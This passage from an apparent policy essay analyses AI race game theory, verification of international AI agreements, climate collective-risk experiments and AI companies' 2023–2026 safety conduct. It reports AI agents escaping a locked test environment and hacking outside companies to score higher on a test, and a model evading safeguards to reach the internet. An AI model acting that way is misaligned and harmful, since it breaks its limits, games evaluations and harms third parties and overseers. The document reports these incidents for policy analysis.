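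When the teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines how safe the leader can be. With an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing by losing safely and would drop almost all its precautions if that could bring victory. The leader therefore can't stay ahead with a safety level higher than the gap. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the leader can choose complete safety. If they are 1.5 and 1.4, its safety level is only 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. The average risk is so high because the gap is less than 1 in three races out of four.

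Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can be a hazard, but that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, for instance, the risk is 42% if the teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

The safest case, in which teams don't even know their own strength, was meant to resemble AI research in 2013. People at the time knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The case fits today's companies less well because they compare their models on public tests.

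### How much is a small lead worth?

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added a parameter, m, for how decisive the race is. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with this probability:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

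Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Public knowledge of capabilities has two opposing effects on a race. If states learn that one is far ahead, both compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to win and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. If they learn that they are close, they cut corners, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. When the outcome depends heavily on luck, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the first effect is stronger.

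With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities if the race is less decisive than m = 6, and safer knowing only their own if it is more decisive. So the warning about public knowledge applies only to highly decisive races, and not to all of those, because with the same µ and enmity, the formulas for a race that the leader always wins give a risk of about 49% whether or not capabilities are public.

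Emery-Xu and colleagues say decisiveness is hard to measure but expect it to rise as research becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and the United States was spending heavily on a secret programme. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would help early on and might do harm near the end. Journalists and intelligence agencies that reported accurately on the last stage of a close race would improve societal epistemics but might also increase the danger.

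Cold War history offers some support. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American estimates greatly exaggerated the Soviet lead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the Americans correctly learned from the launch of Sputnik that they were in a close race, and they sped up their delayed satellite programme. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and provoked no race.

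These examples were chosen to fit the model, and parts of the historical record fit it less well. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was far ahead. Albert Einstein later wrote that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Yet the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Learning that a rival is behind may not be enough to stop a programme that is already under way.

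A closer race can be less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues model states that can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. If the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe version. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

### Why a reliable check can do what a warning cannot

Checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which is called verification, can make restraint worthwhile even when the known danger stays the same. The trust calculation in the previous section can be extended to show this, although RAND did not do so. Suppose each country has a probability d of discovering that the other is accelerating, early enough to speed up as well and restore even odds. Cheating then brings its gain, g, only if it escapes notice. As before, c is the shared cost of acceleration and q is the probability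 that the rival will be cautious. Caution is now the better choice if

q > (1 − d) × g/c

In the example with a gain of 16 and a shared cost of 10, checks that catch half of all cheating in time lower the required trust from an impossible 160% to 80%. Checks that catch 90% lower it to 16%. Evidence of danger could lower it to 16% only by showing that the shared cost was 100, which accurate evidence will never show if the true cost is 10.

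Verification is a form of knowledge, but a better-informed public would not produce it. The rivals have to build the means of checking and let each other use them. In Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, 27 contributors examined which agreements states could check. Some of their main judgements were:

| Agreement | Checkable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
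|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Regulate computation in datacentres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to slow AI development would depend mainly on rules for datacentres, and in 2025 states could not reliably check compliance with such rules. Existing national and regional rules relied on developers to report on their own systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that this self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

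*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify compliance that could eventually overlap, so that one might catch what another missed. Three of them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use could give stronger assurance, but states could probably get round them until engineers solve several open problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections could often replace the missing technology, given enough political will.

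Inspections to prove compliance can expose military and commercial secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it could also be dangerous for inspectors to reveal that the race is close. A good check would therefore show whether a country is complying and very little else. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a check in which devices in a datacentre would record its activity and give the other side only a digital fingerprint of each record. The other side could then demand tests of random samples in a sealed environment that reported only what both had agreed to disclose. The system would deter cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeded the gain from cheating. But a mismatch in the tests might come from a hardware fault, and a cheat could always blame one, so the two sides would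 also need an agreed way to determine the cause.

In late 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from both countries, found that the available verification mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. That month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. The two leaders told each other something about their intentions, but compliance in this area is especially hard to check.

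Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight high-end chips to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading language models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes far more computing power, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting it. Scher lists 28 possible checks, from search warrants to automated code reviews, and warns that some are not ready to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that enforcement will become harder if dangerous systems come to need less computing power, because more actors could then break an agreement.

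Even a check that works may not work for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding computing power, so a country that cheats can advance faster the later it starts. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, it would need fewer than six. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest that states would need to prepare their checks before a pause began.

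Being able to check compliance also doesn't make a country want an agreement that leaves it worse off. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

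## What do people do in experiments when everyone knows the danger?

Game theory describes what self-interested players should do, but real people may cooperate more or less than that. In a laboratory, experimenters can rule out ignorance by telling every player how great the danger is and checking that they understand.

The standard test is the collective-risk game, which the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to model the climate problem. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which the experimenters had announced in advance.

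A fair share of the target is €20. Suppose a player must decide at the start whether to pay that or nothing, and the group will fail if the player pays nothing. With a 90% risk, paying nothing leaves an expected €4. Paying leaves €20 if the others do their part and an expected €2 if they don't, so paying is better if the others are more than about 11% likely to do their part. The table gives the same calculation for all three risks.

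| Chance of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Confidence in the others that makes paying worthwhile | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 11% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 100%, just to break even | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | Paying is never worthwhile | 0 of 10 |

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* notes that most groups in the original game missed the target, and that only about half reached it even at the highest risk. But the failures at 10% were sensible because the whole group did better by gambling, and at 50% reaching the target was worth no more than the gamble. Only the 90% version tests cooperation. It is a six-player stag hunt, and an easy one, because it takes little trust to make paying worthwhile. A player would do well to pay up to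 €36 in total if the group needed it to reach the target. Knowing that the danger was great helped a good deal, but each player would still rather somebody else made up the shortfall.

### When players know where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much money they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know how much they need to contribute. In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips on the group's behalf, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players each proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. The pledges were public but not binding.

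When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. When the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups had no chance of avoiding it, and the tenth had a 7% chance.

Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players are each buying 15 chips. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and bring that player back €0.75. By buying none, the player would save €5.25 but lose €15 because the group would miss the threshold. Nobody gains by cheating if the others keep their word, so the players only have to coordinate, and they can use their pledges to settle how many chips each will buy. The size of the loss matters little as long as it is more than €5.25, which is why uncertainty about it did no harm.

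If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they all know the odds and what they stand to lose.

The same reasoning shows how precisely players must know the threshold for an expensive chip to be worth buying. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This covers the €1 price only if R is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by comparing five ranges, with ten groups for each.

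| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory said it would. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results and appear to come from the same sessions, so they are not a second confirmation.)

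This is the best experimental evidence that knowledge can produce cooperation. Telling players where the threshold lay turned almost certain failure into success for eight groups out of ten, even though nobody policed them or gave them a way to punish cheats. It also made them trust each other more, because each could see that the others had good reason to keep their promises. Mistrust here was partly a result of not knowing enough, rather than a wholly separate obstacle to cooperation.

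However, players had to know the threshold very precisely. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 saved no group. Even when players knew the exact threshold, one person could ruin the outcome for everyone. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had given far less than promised.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether learning more about a threshold partway through a game can still help. Their 240 participants played ten rounds in groups of six, starting with $40 each. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group contributed less than the threshold amount. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the exact threshold unexpectedly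 learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

Large uncertainty again undermined cooperation. Only the narrower of the two warnings helped, and not reliably. Incentives may partly explain why it wasn't more reliable. To be certain of safety after that warning, a group had to raise $132, or $22 from each player. The last dollar each player paid would have reduced their own expected loss by only about 68 cents, so a self-interested player would have stopped a little short of $22.

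### What promises and inequality change

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the collective-risk game with a 50% chance of loss. For the first three rounds, a computer made the payments. In some groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, who therefore had €12 more than the others when players began choosing their own payments. Players in half the groups could also announce twice how much they intended to pay.

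| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Equal players without pledges succeeded five times out of ten, compared with one out of ten in Milinski's experiment at the same risk. One likely reason is that €36 was already in the fund when the players took over, so carrying on was worth €20 to each of them and giving up only €17.

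Pledges raised the number of successes from 7 in 20 to 13 in 20. With so few groups, even if pledges did nothing, an improvement at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. But the players largely kept their word, as Barrett and Dannenberg's players did when they knew the threshold. Promises seem to work when people have an interest in keeping them, and otherwise to become a way of manipulating others. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, Barrett and Dannenberg's players proposed higher targets than those who knew it was 150, and then bought about half as many chips.

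When some players were richer than others, the players also disagreed about who should pay. Among the poor players, 90% agreed that the rich should contribute more, but only 62% of the rich players did. Groups tended to succeed when the rich players gave generously as soon as they were free to choose. All the players knew the same facts about the danger, so more facts about it would not have settled the dispute.

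*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment in which groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, because cooperative players were less inclined to give up when their group fell behind, though committed free riders took no notice. Being watched may also help. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a game in which students paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. They gave more after reading expert information, and substantially more when the other players could see who was giving.

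### Experiments with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a prize for finishing first, which climate games lack. About 340 people recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, safe development moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner who had always chosen unsafe development ran a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything. The risk was smaller for winners who had chosen it less often.

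Two players who always chose unsafe development could expect to earn about 61 units each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle risk (60%) and 7 at the highest (90%), compared with 59 for two who always chose safe development. At the two higher risks, the choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other. Yet from the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% of the time at each of the higher ones. Raising the known risk from 60% to 90% cut the expected earnings of two always-unsafe players by three-quarters but made no detectable difference to how often players chose unsafe development.

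The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance, and the link was weaker and only borderline significant in a model that allowed for differences between pairs. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still, because the effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The planned comparison between the 60% and 90% risks is a firmer result than either of these.

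Wargames about AI are more realistic than laboratory games but provide weaker evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that lasts four or five hours and usually has four teams, representing governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Players can bargain and change their plans in ways that laboratory games don't allow, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell why a session ended as it did.

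Humans easily won one session of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, in which the US government was competent, very worried about AI and leading an international agreement to pause. The AIs easily won another session, in which China was the competent and worried power and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life. The designers had written much of this into the roles, but the contrast still suggests that it matters a great deal which government understands the danger, because China had less leverage over the AI race than the US did.

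### From students to companies and states

Most of these players were students, risking pocket money in anonymous groups they would never meet again. Companies and governments have reputations to protect, and they can sign contracts, pass laws and punish one another, all of which should make cooperation easier. But the students faced a danger nobody disputed, under rules nobody could change, and had no shareholders or voters to answer to. Tavoni and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, since controlling emissions is far more complex than coordinating on a known threshold.

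These differences make the failures more informative than the successes. If people can't always cooperate when the danger is certain and everyone knows that everyone has been told, there is little reason to think that awareness alone would be enough in a messier world. Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence that informed governments would succeed. None of these experiments combines a prize for the winner with a catastrophe that hits everyone, the combination people fear most from AI. In the collective-risk game, players can also make up for someone who contributes too little, but if any one developer could cause a disaster alone, the others' restraint would not prevent it.

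The encouraging results also depend on a threshold that people can locate. For AI, this might be the level of capability beyond which humans could not regain control. Nobody knows where that level is, and there is no agreed range for it. If Yudkowsky is right that the first critical failure would leave no one to try again, nobody could find it by experiment either. Climate scientists have a similar problem, even with much better data. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deep uncertainty makes tipping points ineffective as triggers for action. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some experimenters found that groups did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds than when they knew nothing about them, while others found no significant effect.

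Barrett and Dannenberg's formula gives some support to spreading the word about AI risk, because the tolerable range of uncertainty grows in proportion to the loss. If their players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and a threshold that could be anywhere from 100 to 200 would have left them with a coordination problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma. People who believed they would lose everything by crossing the threshold might therefore hold back without knowing exactly where it was. But the tolerable range shrinks as people have to give up more to hold back, and giving up a lead in AI could be a very large sacrifice.

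Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives when nobody can reduce the uncertainty enough. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country loses more from exclusion than it gains by free riding, joining is in its interest as long as the others join too, wherever the threshold lies.

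## What have AI companies and governments done since they acknowledged the risk?

The heads of the leading AI companies have faced something like the experimenters' game since at least 2023, when several of them publicly acknowledged that AI might cause human extinction. What they have done since then shows how people respond to such a danger when fortunes and national power are at stake. But nobody can control what they know or check what they privately believe, as an experimenter could.

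### Statements and conduct from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, registered a new AI company, xAI, that March and announced it in July.

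In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was easier to sign because it committed them to nothing. Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

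At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. At the Paris summit in February 2025, however, JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

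Governments also adopted some binding rules. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the American government, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The European Union now requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish their safety plans. None of these rules has limited how fast a company may develop more capable models.

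The companies' main response was to write safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The basic idea is that if a model acquires a specified dangerous ability, the company must have matching safeguards in place before it goes further. Later versions made these promises depend more openly on what rivals do:

- In October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small.
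- In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant organisations did something similar.
- In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
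- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It would now delay if it was leading the race and also judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping alone wouldn't have helped anyone.

In a stag hunt, it is sensible for a company to show restraint only if its rivals do. But the clauses of 2024 and 2025 mostly describe when a company may become less careful because a rival has, and contain little about matching a rival that becomes more careful. If every company has such a clause, one reckless developer could release all the others from their promises.

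### What the leaders estimated, and what they spent

Some company leaders have put numbers on the danger.

| Date | Leader | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman | No figure, but the worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| October 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation |
| March 2024 | Musk | 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity |
| July 2025 | Hassabis | No figure, but "non-zero" and probably not negligible |
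| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |

These estimates are hard to compare, since a civilisational catastrophe need not kill everyone, and all of them are remarks from interviews and public events. Still, 25% is very high for someone who is building the technology. In the simple model described earlier, if the alternative is that nobody builds, a lone builder facing a 25% chance of doom comes out ahead only if success is at least a third as good as doom is bad. A company leader who expects others to build anyway is instead comparing building with leaving it to those others.

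Spending rose sharply over the same period. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $150 billion or so on capital projects in 2023 and more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it on datacentres for AI. Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, the month its chief executive signed the extinction statement, and 180 times that amount in its stock market flotation in November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the flotation raised $81 billion, the most on record.

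Releases also became more frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and then released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within about four months. Version numbers are partly marketing, and OpenAI released other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but releases do not appear to have slowed.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still considered the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

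The companies' position shifted over the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

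A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary, but they did not ask for one immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it believed that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open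 Letter*).

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that it was time to pace AI development. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

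Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown among democracies could last no longer than the American companies' lead over China.

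Others openly disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, urged developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted regulation that protected them from competitors.

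The American government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

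On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and power to hold back models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait by itself. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work.

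Hours later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

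Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation. Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but the many firms making small, specialised models could not. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that by 2 December, eleven weeks after the September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

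### Why do people who name the danger go on building?

There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts somewhat different conduct.

| Explanation | Conduct it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rivals trap them | They do little alone but support strict rules for everyone |
| They think the risk is smaller than their statements suggest | They take modest precautions and slow down when new evidence alarms them |
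| They want the prize | They resist costly limits, even ones that would bind their rivals too |
| They think their own participation lowers the risk | They enter the race to improve it, and spend any lead on safety |

The first explanation fits the safety frameworks and the employees' letter very well. It also fits Anthropic's willingness to wait 14 days alone while wanting the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, which is how a company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave.

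But being trapped in the race can't explain why people entered it, since competitors couldn't have ruined companies that didn't exist yet. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and Musk started xAI in the month he signed the pause letter. Each new company also added competition, which generally makes restraint harder.

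Competitive pressure may also constrain the companies less than they suggest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced its own delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company. If Anthropic could withstand six weeks, it might have withstood a somewhat longer delay as well.

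The second explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". His 25% may be an estimate for the whole world, including careless developers, while he thinks the risk from careful development is much lower. If so, he isn't knowingly taking a 25% risk with everyone's lives. Some of his staff appear more worried. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

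The companies' timing also fits this explanation. They did not slow down after signing a statement about extinction in 2023, but OpenAI paused after its own systems misbehaved, and Amodei changed his mind after seeing how fast AI was advancing and what the Hugging Face agents had done. Specific evidence seems to have influenced them more than general agreement about the danger did.

AI companies have a lot of money at stake. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it. Quartz took Amodei's January essay to mean that the reward is so tempting that nobody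 inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

Companies that want to win more than they want safety might still support regulation, because rules that burden small competitors more could protect the leaders' profits, so it matters which rules they support. Audits and risk assessments might well help large companies in the way Sacks describes. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build a better one would mainly slow the companies at the frontier, especially whichever was ahead. A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to propose such a wait unless it expected the proposal to fail or feared something stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

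OpenAI's record is also mixed. Altman postponed the company's stock market listing, saying it had too much safety work to do, but kept seeking private investment. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill. The bill would also have bound its large rivals, so opposing it seems to fit a company that wants to win the AI race better than one trapped in it, though OpenAI said it preferred federal rules.

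Anthropic's stated reason for existing is the belief that its own participation helps. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This explanation predicts that a company would move staff to safety work and delay a model while ahead.

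Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate. Whether Anthropic has lowered the overall risk depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it, which nobody can observe. The belief that this strategy reduces risk is also convenient for anyone who holds it, because it makes building AI the responsible thing to do. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to want stronger evidence than the company's own account.

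No single explanation covers the whole record. The most plausible combination is that these leaders expect others to build advanced AI whatever they do, think they would handle it better, and believe that careful development is fairly safe. Competition limits how much care they take, and the potential rewards make all three beliefs easier to hold. Their beliefs about how rivals would respond and how hard alignment is are factual and could be wrong. So the unforced errors that Finnveden worries about may partly explain the conduct of even those who talk openly about extinction.

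### Does knowledge just need more time?

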